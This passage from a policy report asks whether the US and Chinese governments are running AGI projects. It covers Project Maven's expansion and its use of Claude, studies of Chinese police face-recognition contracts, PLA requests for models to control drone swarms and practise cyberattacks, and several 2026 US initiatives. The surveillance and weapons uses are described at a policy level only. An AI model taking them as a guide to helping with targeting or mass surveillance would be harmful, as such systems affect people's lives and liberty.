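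In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it stable, long-term funding. By then the system was helping to choose targets in the war with Iran. According to Harper, Mazol said in September that its users had increased from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Tom's Hardware gave a lower count of more than 20,000 active users in the spring, so the official figure may include people who have an account but rarely use it.

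Maven's uses have also widened. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases" and that he wanted to connect supply chains back to procurement. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems.

Most of this expansion from one narrow use to many came from connecting more data and tools, although it looks like the path we would expect if the by-product argument were right. The part that finds objects in images still relies on computer-vision software trained on millions of labelled pictures, and a vehicle detector doesn't learn to plan deliveries when logistics officers start using the system.

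Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says that Maven's software used Claude, a general model made by Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over safety limits. Unlike the engineers of the imaginary drone, who trained their own general model, Palantir used one that Anthropic already sold to the public. There is no public evidence that Maven's footage or targeting data helped to train Claude, and the rules on classified data make it unlikely.

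When Google left Project Maven in 2018, it gave up the military customer and the drone footage, yet it remained one of the leading developers of general models. Maven may have been valuable to the Pentagon, but Google may not have needed it to build them.

### What Chinese police contracts did for face-recognition companies

The best quantitative evidence for the by-product argument comes from China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied whether working for the police helped face-recognition companies create products for other customers. They identified 7,837 such companies, searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that 1,095 of the companies had won at least one. Chinese companies must register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the economists could also count each company's releases.

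The economists compared companies that had all worked for the police, but in places with different numbers of cameras. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have been misleading, because the police may choose the best companies, and a contract brings money and connections as well as data.

They called a contract "data-rich" if the local area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median when the police signed it, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. For 387 companies the first police contract was data-rich, and for 532 it was data-scarce. The economists then estimated this equation:

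yᵢₜ = Σ β₁ₜ·Tᵢₜ·Dataᵢ + Σ β₂ₜ·Tᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of commercial products that company i has released by half-year t, and Tᵢₜ marks the time before or after its first contract. Dataᵢ is 1 if the contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise. γᵢ accounts for lasting differences between companies, αₜ accounts for changes that affected the whole industry, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained variation. β₂ measures how the output of a company with a data-scarce contract changes around the time of that contract. β₁, which the economists wanted to estimate, measures the extra output of a company with a data-rich contract.

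They ran the same comparison for government software. After three years the results were as follows, measured from just before the contract.

| Additional products | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

Beraja and colleagues report the differences as increases of 20.2 percent in commercial software and 51.9 percent in government software. The commercial estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Still, the work for the police did not crowd out work for shops and other private customers.

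In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. A company with access to those images could train an algorithm to recognise people, then adapt it to follow shoppers round a store. Companies with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and moving data, which suggests they learned to manage large datasets. The commercial result barely changed when the economists accounted for this, so they think the data, or the algorithms trained on it, helped directly.

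Companies with data-rich contracts tended to be older and better funded, which could have explained their success. But the two groups' output had not diverged before they won their contracts. The result also held when the economists adjusted for contract value, the kind of work and local income, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai.

The measurements have weaknesses. The economists could not see which data each company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras nearby. The neural network they used to sort products by customer had a median accuracy of only 72 percent, though stricter sorting gave similar results.

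A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that local police bought more face recognition after protests and other political unrest. Two years after winning its first politically motivated contract, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and was three times as likely to start exporting. This estimate measures the effect of winning the contract, while the first study isolated the extra effect of more data, so the larger number doesn't mean that unrest matters more than data.

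Unrest might simply have been more common where business was booming. To check this, the economists used local weather to predict unrest, and found much the same effect. They also found no sign that companies without contracts had lost out.

These studies are good evidence that surveillance spending can stimulate innovation outside policing. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because all the companies worked on face recognition. Software that tracks shoppers does nearly the same job as software that tracks suspects. The studies measured how many products a company released, not how many kinds of task one of its models could do. *AI-tocracy* describes the new products as generally "micro-inventions rather than macro-inventions".

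The data also worked unusually well for this purpose, because a face in a shop looks like a face in the street. General models learn largely from text, pictures and code, much of which companies can collect without a police contract. Experience and money might carry over better than data. SenseTime, a face-recognition company that had sold to Chinese police, released a family of large general models in 2023. But those models did not lead the field, and rivals without its police business were able to build such models too, which makes SenseTime a weaker example of the by-product route.

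### What the Chinese armed forces ask for

If military demand were leading Chinese companies towards general AI, the military's orders might show it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 for *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026).

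Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The PLA wanted software to detect American ships and submarines, recognise people by their faces or walk, and make deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A company with six months to deliver a ship detector has little time for research on general intelligence, though it may well use a general model if one is already available.

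Some requests were broader. The PLA wanted software that would follow world news and predict what would happen next. One request appeared to be for a system combining specialised models with general ones ("large foundation models") to work on video, images, speech, text and code. The supplier would have to make these models work together, but would not have to invent a more general one.

Later requests specify commercial general models by name. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request from August 2025 for a system built on a DeepSeek model that would translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A single model would do jobs that once needed several. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted to use it in a system for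 practising cyberattacks.

In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Sixteen chips are enough to run such a model and perhaps adapt it, but far too few to train a leading one. McFaul and Bresnick say that, to their knowledge, Chinese companies, not the government, are developing the country's most capable models.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Alibaba out of online shopping, so neither began as a weapons or surveillance business. The PLA also asks for models from iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has worked with the police, so Chinese surveillance work may have contributed to the general models the PLA now uses.

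The public requests exclude classified documents, and the PLA published many of them to attract companies that had not worked with it before, so they probably overstate the role of small commercial projects. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies still led AI-related defence procurement, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it studied reported no state ownership, and these companies won 764 contracts. A secret military laboratory could be training a general model, but at least some units seem to have nothing better than what companies already offer.

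### Could many narrow systems add up to AGI?

The argument so far is based on the assumption that general capability would come from one model. Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that it could instead come from a collection of specialised services. One service might translate, another design circuits and a third diagnose illnesses.

In his argument, a coordinating system would send each new task to a suitable service in the collection or split it between several. If no suitable service existed, other services that specialise in AI research would develop one. As the collection grew, it would become able to do nearly anything, although no single part would have general ability or pursue its own goals across every field. Judged by what it could do, the whole collection would count as generally intelligent.

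If Drexler is right, a state could have AGI without owning a general model, and an inspector who checked its programmes one at a time would miss it. The Pentagon already oversees more than 685 AI-related projects tied to weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. But they form a collection in Drexler's sense only if something can assign tasks across all of them and create missing services. Separate budgets and secrecy rules keep such projects apart. Maven connects some of them, but people still have to decide what to add and then build it.

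The main reply to Drexler is that general models have made it wasteful to develop every service separately. Suppose a ministry has n tasks. Training a separate model for each costs F, so the total is nF. Training a general model costs G and adapting it to each task costs a, so the total is G + na. The general model is cheaper once n is greater than G/(F − a). With invented figures of $20 million for F, $1 million for a and $1 billion for G, it becomes cheaper at the 53rd task.

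If a company has already paid to develop a general model, a ministry needs to pay only for a licence and adaptation, which could cost less than a specialised model even for the ministry's first task. This also makes general AI less likely to emerge as a by-product of weapons and surveillance programmes, because a supplier with a new military requirement can start with another company's general model instead of widening its own narrow one.

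Drexler accepts much of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, his review of the original report, he writes that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that large language models use a single general technology for translation, medical questions, coding and much else. He also concedes that general systems that act on their own may be easier to build than he had thought.

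But he maintains that the services model still describes how people use AI. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and in his words, "Generality facilitates specialization." The PLA unit that wanted DeepSeek to analyse flight paths was asking for a service, which supports his view. His critics are right, however, that general capability came first and the specialised services came from adapting it. That matters more for whether general AI would emerge as a by-product of weapons and surveillance programmes.

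Weapons programmes will probably keep paying for specialised models, which is another reason not to expect these programmes to produce AGI. A small drone may have too little computing power to run a general model and no connection to one running elsewhere, and a model trained on ordinary text and photographs may be poor at interpreting sonar.

### Which way does the technology flow?

In the United States and China, weapons and surveillance systems now seem to get general capability mainly from companies' models. Maven used Claude, and Chinese military units ask for DeepSeek. Capability still moves in the other direction too, as the face-recognition studies show, but the best evidence for this concerns a narrow technology and ends in 2019.

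The size of the Pentagon's AI budget also makes it unlikely that American military demand is driving general AI. The 2026 budget has $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to a Tom's Hardware article whose headline suggests that the money is all for Maven. Of that total, $9.4 billion is for drones and other unmanned aircraft and $1.2 billion is for supporting AI software. The total is less than 2 percent of the capital spending that the four big American technology companies planned for 2026, and the software portion is about a sixth of one percent. Not all of the companies' spending is for AI, and secret budgets may hold more military funding, but military buyers would have to spend far more to become the main reason for building larger models.

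Military programmes could still affect general models. A company might train a model to plan operations because the Pentagon will pay for it, and some of that skill could carry over to civilian planning. If Congress funds it, AI Arsenal would let contractors train models on secret data that companies can't use now. The contractors would probably start with an existing general model and make it better at military work, which would not necessarily make it more general.

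A weapons programme could be among the first places where a government uses AGI it did not develop. If the company that supplied the model in a targeting system like Maven built AGI, the army could receive it as a software update. The budget might still describe the programme as software for finding targets.

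## Does the United States have an AGI project?

No American programme on the public record passes all four tests for a deliberate AGI project. But officials have often used the language of such a project since 2024. An advisory commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI's arrival. President Trump compared a science programme to the Manhattan Project, and in September 2026 he renamed the field "Super Intelligence".

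### The commission's Manhattan Project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under the system that ranks defence orders. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, quotes the recommendation in full.

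A DX rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sold, for space in existing data centres and for electrical transformers, but it would not let the government seize a company's property. The commission had identified a real obstacle, because the largest project Berg and Ho describe depends on pooling private companies' chips. The rating would supply some of the legal authority for that.

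The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task. The first requirement is close to this report's definition of AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence, so a contractor could meet the first and still be years from meeting the second.

The recommendation clearly passes the goal test, but it is less clear who would have directed the work. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in early 2025 that it would need contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contractors. But on the Manhattan Project, General Groves told DuPont what to design, while a contract with an AI company might only buy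 what the company was already developing.

The commission gave little evidence for its most expensive proposal. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear almost nowhere else in the commission's nearly 800-page report, even though one chapter covers competition with China over AI. The newsletter tentatively suggested that some commissioners had inserted the idea to test the public's reaction.

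One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but critics found nothing in the report to support him. Kuiken argued instead that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. That is a reason to prepare under uncertainty, but it would justify the same programme whether or not China was racing.

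Some of Hyperdimensional's other criticisms now look weaker. The newsletter doubted that large general models would matter much for drones and target recognition, but Maven has since used one. It also questioned whether anybody would need data centres costing $100 billion, partly because it expected the next generation of models to disappoint. Models have kept improving, and the largest technology companies planned to spend several times that sum in 2026.

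Hyperdimensional's practical questions are harder to dismiss. The commission did not explain who would lead the project, whether the leading companies would have to merge, or who would choose between their technical approaches. It also did not explain whether their many foreign employees could take part, or how the government could organise these companies into one project while pursuing antitrust cases against several of them. Hyperdimensional also cast doubt on whether the United States would win a race run by governments. It quoted the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and put all its best chips there.

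When Axios spoke to the commissioners, they were still circulating the report, and Congress was busy with a budget bill. Congress did not go on to pass a law creating or funding such a programme. The closest it came was ordering the Pentagon to set up a committee.

### From an AGI committee to a futures committee

In December 2025 Congress turned Senator Rounds's proposed AGI committee into the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, under Section 1535 of the annual defence act. The proposal and the final section (texts from the US Senate and AGORA) share a structure and many phrases, but Congress made the committee's duties more cautious.

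| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI | Systems more advanced than any now existing, including any that approach or achieve AGI |
| Technology | Analyse the technologies that would support AGI | Much the same, with forecasts over several periods |
| Rival states | Assess their path "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Assess their uses of AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
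| Money | Work out the resources needed, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Describe broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Safeguards | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails, plus ways for people to keep making decisions and to override the AI |

The most important change is in the row on money, where Congress left out purchase commitments and loan guarantees. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something once it exists, and a loan guarantee makes it cheaper for a company to borrow in the meantime. The Pentagon could have used these tools to help a company pay for AGI before there was any AGI to buy. Rounds only wanted the committee to consider them, but even that would have been a step towards financing AGI.

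Congress also dropped the assumption in Rounds's wording that rival states were trying to build AGI. The enacted wording leaves open whether they have pursued it at all, so the committee must look for the evidence that the commission did not provide.

Neither version of the bill requires the Pentagon to build anything. The committee has to write policy, forecast the technology, study its effects on commanders, and plan how to adopt advanced AI and defend against it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* took its definition of AGI from IBM because the bill didn't contain one.

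The committee's members are powerful enough to start something larger. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together, and the Pentagon's chief financial officer and the second-ranking officers of the armed services are also members. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. They worry that its busy members will send junior officials in their place, who will simply write a report that meets the legal requirements.

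The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet at least once every three months. In March Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to brief congressional staff on its plans within 60 days. By 30 June no public document showed that the committee existed or had met, according to Basumallik and colleagues, and there seems to have been no public sign of a meeting since. It may still have met, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. Depending on when it first met, the committee may hold only three or four meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. It then has nothing more to deliver in the 11 months before it closes at the end of that year.

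A small committee can precede a large project. Roosevelt's uranium committee started with $6,000, but it spent the money on experiments. The Pentagon's committee has no money for research, and it is studying how to prepare for AGI that somebody else may build. For now, it fails the money and direction tests.

The rest of the defence act supports the same conclusion. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up its adoption and others to set rules for its use. They include a common method for assessing models, secure computing environments where staff can experiment, and security standards for contractors. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president likewise told the Pentagon to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

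### A Manhattan Project for science

The Genesis Mission has money, people and a plan. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, that calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison suits the Department of Energy, which runs the mission and traces its national laboratories to the Manhattan Project. But the mission's goal is to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery".

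The department is to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and its laboratories into one system. Scientists would use it to train large models for particular fields and build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. In battery research, for example, a model could predict which of millions of possible materials are worth testing. An agent could then plan the experiments, a robotic laboratory could run them, and the results would improve the next predictions.

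Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the system working on at least one. Genesis could therefore succeed by its own standards with a model that was excellent at designing batteries but could do nothing else. An AGI project would need a different measure of success, such as performance on tasks that nobody had listed in advance.

The department announced its first awards on 22 July 2026. It chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* ("The US formally launches the Genesis Mission") by Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Their fields include nuclear energy, new materials, quantum computing, particle physics and climate prediction. Huxiu says the mission is not to train a bigger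 chatbot.

The largest award in Huxiu's account is $60 million over three years for Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. Its engineers want to use AI to help design, build and run a nuclear reactor at least twice as fast as usual, and to cut operating costs by more than half. A working reactor would not show that the AI could do other kinds of work.

Most of the other teams get about nine months to show results before competing for a second round of funding, which the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about a tenth of them to win. Some scientists said that short deadlines reward whatever a team can demonstrate quickly, and DARPA's vision researchers could have said the same in the 1980s. This kind of funding is a poor way to pursue general capability, but it may be a sensible way to find out which scientific uses of AI work.

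The White House says the federal government has announced more than $5 billion for Genesis, according to a Russian version of its fact sheet published by 1news.az (2026). Even if the government spent all of that in one year, the spending would be about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak, measured as a share of GDP. Companies have also promised contributions, such as $40 million of cloud computing from Microsoft.

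The best argument that Genesis is really an AGI project is that it aims to automate research. A system that could read the literature, form a hypothesis, design the experiment and interpret the results in any field would have very broad abilities, and one of the definitions RAND collected treats automating AI research as AGI. The order also promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development". Perhaps officials have chosen science as a respectable way to pursue something more general, as Kahn tried to do with his "generic applications".

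But Trump's order asks for "domain-specific foundation models", which divide the work by field. It also tells the department to arrange partnerships with companies that have advanced AI, so the general part of an automated scientist could come from a commercial model, as Maven's did. The idea also didn't begin with talk of a race to superintelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* notes that it resembles FASST, an initiative on AI for science and security that the same department launched in 2024 under President Biden.

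Genesis passes the survival test, because the government could drop the nuclear-weapons challenges, or any other single use, and the rest would continue. The department also directs much of the work. But the goal of Genesis is scientific results rather than AGI, and its funding pays for those results, so it fails the tests for both goal and funding.

### A new name for the same technology

The renaming of 2026 sounds more like an AGI project than any earlier step. Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September, and the White House published it as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order covers nearly everything agencies write, apart from statutes and older documents, but the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one.

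The order followed a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders. The Hindustan Times reported that Trump wanted to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent of people preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A more attractive name is an easy response to these figures and doesn't require anyone to train a model.

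Little else changed, judging by the agencies' responses. NIST, the federal standards institute, updated its AI page the next day. The page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the institute's AI Risk Management Framework. On 23 October the Marine Corps told its staff that the new term covered the same technologies and that the rules on security, privacy, buying and responsible use had not changed.

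On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the "Super Intelligence Office". Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, called this "a clear signal" of its direction and spoke of "sovereign Super Intelligence". But The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also said existing programmes would "continue uninterrupted under the new banner". Maven is one of these programmes. The Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for a very narrow task, laying out the systems inside a planned attack submarine.

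Trump does not seem to mean a future machine either. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told other leaders that "Americans invented SI" and that the United States was the world leader in it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If Americans have already invented SI, a project can't have the goal of building it. The newspaper printed the term as "superintelligence", which could easily lead readers to think he was claiming to have machines far beyond human ability.

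The White House's fact sheet, in the version from 1news.az, also applies the new name to an earlier policy. It describes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a plan to win the "SI" race, although nobody in government used that term when the plan came out. An official statement about "Super Intelligence" is evidence of a new project only if it would still describe one with the words changed back to "artificial intelligence". With that change, most of these statements would describe things the government was already doing.

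The name could matter more if the order leads to a new legal definition. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose one that reflected the abilities of today's most advanced systems. According to Sky TG24's *AI in USA si chiamerà Super Intelligenza* (2026), the adviser also had to consider whether the new definition should amend, widen or replace the existing legal definition of AI. The president can't rewrite the statute alone, but if Congress adopted a definition that covered only systems far beyond human ability, a budget line for "Super Intelligence" would no longer pay for simple software such as a spam filter. A definition that only praised current products would change very little.

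### An accord and a task force

On the day of the renaming, Trump said the heads of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the accord would in effect leave the companies to police their own development of the technology. In terms of the four tests, that is close to the opposite of state direction, because the companies decide what to build and also check whether they are building it safely.

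Five days later Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

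*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and lists the investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

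This gives the Force the kind of access to the president that Vannevar Bush had in 1941. But Bush also controlled research contracts, and the White House has announced no budget for the Force. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Force will not operate as a research laboratory.

Most of its known tasks concern risk. The reported charter covers biological threats and threats to banks, power stations, transport, farming, water and emergency services. Its members will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about hacking, security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the members will look for ways to improve the government's response using its existing powers.

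The Force has 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's. The Force might recommend a federal AGI project, since Clayton has told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". But its reported charter also covers civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, which suggests that the government is deciding how to treat AI built by others.

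The Justice Department then set up its own "Super Intelligence Task Force" on 5 November. The task force is supposed to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Measured against the four tests, the official steps look like this.

| Step | Goal | Money | Direction | Survival |
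|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation | Yes | Requested, never granted | Left open | Yes, had it existed |
| Pentagon steering committee | No, it prepares for AGI | No | No | Nothing is being built |
| Genesis Mission | No, scientific discovery | For science only | Yes, in large part | Yes |
| "Super Intelligence" renaming | No | No | No | Nothing is being built |
| "Super Intelligence Force" | No, it coordinates policy | None announced | No | Nothing is being built |

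### Could all of this add up to a project?

Judging each step alone, as the table does, may miss how the steps work together. A national project can be spread across several offices and budgets. The president could name the goal, the intelligence chief could coordinate the agencies, and the Department of Energy could supply data and supercomputers. Other officials could speed up permits for data centres and help to sell American technology abroad, while private companies pay for the largest models. The country would then be organised around advanced AI, even though no programme in the federal budget had that purpose.

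Some foreign commentators read American policy roughly this way. Mei Yang (2026) claims in the title of a Chinese essay that the United States is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an analysis from Vietnam's state radio, is more careful. It accepts that the renaming doesn't mean machines have surpassed people, but argues that superintelligence, which does not yet exist, is becoming a guiding idea for American policy, industry and national strategy.

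VOV connects this to a change in what the United States and China compete over. It cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that by March 2026 the best American model was about 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. The United States had 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. If models are nearly equal, chips, electricity and buildings may decide who leads, and a government can do a great deal about those without training a model itself.

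The White House has given some support to this reading. It claims in its fact sheet that the new name will keep agencies focused on expanding the technology's capabilities and uses. It declares on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Officials who repeat a goal often enough may start to plan for it, and a future president could treat the slogan as a commitment.

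The same website gives a less dramatic account of winning, in which the country with the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. A country could have the largest ecosystem by selling more chips and software than anyone else, without building the most general model. The initiatives on the site include AI lessons for schoolchildren and a national student competition, as well as Genesis and faster permits for data centres.

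The stronger objection is that the government does not control the work. None of the measures here lets an official tell a company to train a more general model, or cancel the work if it goes badly. If the government stopped helping, the companies would probably build more slowly, but they would continue, because they have their own money and reasons. American governments helped to build up railways and airlines in a similar way, without owning them. Calling the current policy an AGI project would make the term cover almost any support for the technology industry.

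Mei Yang and VOV are still right that the absence of a federal AGI laboratory is weak evidence of how close the United States is to AGI. They describe the third route, in which companies build AGI and the state helps them, buys from them or takes control later. On the evidence so far, the US government is taking this route.

A name change can also come after a change in policy. The Pentagon added "Defense" to ARPA's name in 1972, after it had already changed what it was willing to fund. If the government's purpose really changed in 2026, the evidence would probably be a budget for training general models or an official whose job depended on how capable those models became.

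### What the November elections change

Congress would have to fund any such project, because a president can't legally spend tens of billions of dollars on it without a vote. The commission addressed its Manhattan Project proposal to Congress for that reason. Trump's order on Genesis states seven times, in varying words, that the spending depends on available appropriations.

The elections of November 2026 made that vote harder to win. Engadget reported that Democrats had won majorities and would probably investigate what the technology companies had done in the previous two years. The new Congress meets in January 2027, so it will receive the reports from the Pentagon committee and the Force. Any resulting request for money will go to lawmakers who have reasons to distrust the president and the companies he works with.

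Some Democrats had already criticised the Force. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Their demands for legislation and safeguards could lead to a better-funded federal role in testing AI, but that would not bring the government closer to building AGI.

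Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence may also get more attention, though a Democratic majority would not necessarily support it, and Trump could veto it. He has less power to get spending he wants, because he can't use a veto to fund something Congress has refused to fund.

Genesis is probably the most likely of these programmes to survive. It resembles a Biden-era initiative, and its awards went to universities and laboratories across the country, which should give it supporters in both parties, much as NASA's contracts did for the space station. The Force costs little and could continue with existing officials. The steering committee will close at the end of 2027 unless the new Congress extends it.

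A crash programme for AGI would need far more money than any of them, and its sponsors would have to persuade a divided government to pay for something companies are already trying to build. Both parties want to stay ahead, so fear of China could still change enough minds, as Gagarin's flight changed Kennedy's.

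## Do China and other states pursue AGI by name?

One of the American commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 claimed that China was already racing towards AGI. Since 2023, Chinese leaders have named general AI as something to develop, and a state-backed institute in Beijing exists to build it. But most of China's national AI policy aims to get factories, offices and public services to use existing kinds of AI, so specialists disagree about how seriously to take the goal of general AI.

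### What Chinese leaders asked for in 2023

In late April 2023 the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, discussed general AI. According to the published summary of the meeting, they wanted China to attach importance to developing it, build an "innovation ecosystem" around it and guard against the risks. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, calls this the first time a Politburo meeting summary had promoted general AI systems. The summary's sentence on general AI includes no budget, deadline or institution to do the work.

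The city government of Beijing, where many of China's leading AI companies and institutes are based, supplied some of the detail within weeks. It published 21 measures on computing power, data, models, uses and regulation, according to *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023). Officials were most worried about chips, which American export controls had made harder to get, and called the need for computing power "urgent". They planned to subsidise and pool the machines of Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre, give local developers of large models priority, and borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei.

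The city also wanted to make more training data available and to fund research on reasoning and on alternative ways of building general AI. Heide notes that it even asked for work on "intent alignment", methods for making a model do what its users intend.

These measures tied public money to general models but left companies to decide which models to train. The city's main target was for its core AI industries to reach 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion) by 2025, which they could have done by selling ordinary chatbots.

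### One Chinese term, two meanings

The Politburo wanted 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI (AI that can do many different jobs). AGI doesn't exist yet, but a government could buy general-purpose AI today.

English versions of the same documents therefore differ. Che translated the Politburo's phrase as "artificial general intelligence" in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*, while Heide translated it as "general artificial intelligence". The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) used "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" in its own English text of the measures. Georgetown's CSET used "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" when it translated the measures' title in *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024).

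William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two CSET analysts, told The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the term for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Hannas and Chang have studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They think both countries are "talking the same endgame".

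CSET's own translators are less sure, and chose "general purpose AI" for an essay by Zhu, in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. They explained in a note that this was closer to how Chinese writers usually use the term. An official newspaper, the Economic Daily, defined the term in 2023 as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition doesn't mention human ability, and a company could claim all four qualities for a chatbot.

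Context is often a better guide than the dictionary to what officials mean by "general AI". Beijing's 2023 measures are meant to promote growth of the city's "AGI sector", which must mean an industry that already exists. But the same measures call for "new paths" to general AI through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which learns by acting in a real or simulated body. Products already on sale wouldn't need new paths, so the officials probably meant AGI there, or at least something well beyond the models of 2023.

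Writers add to the confusion when they apply "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, to Chinese policy, as VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* does.

### An institute with AGI as its only mission

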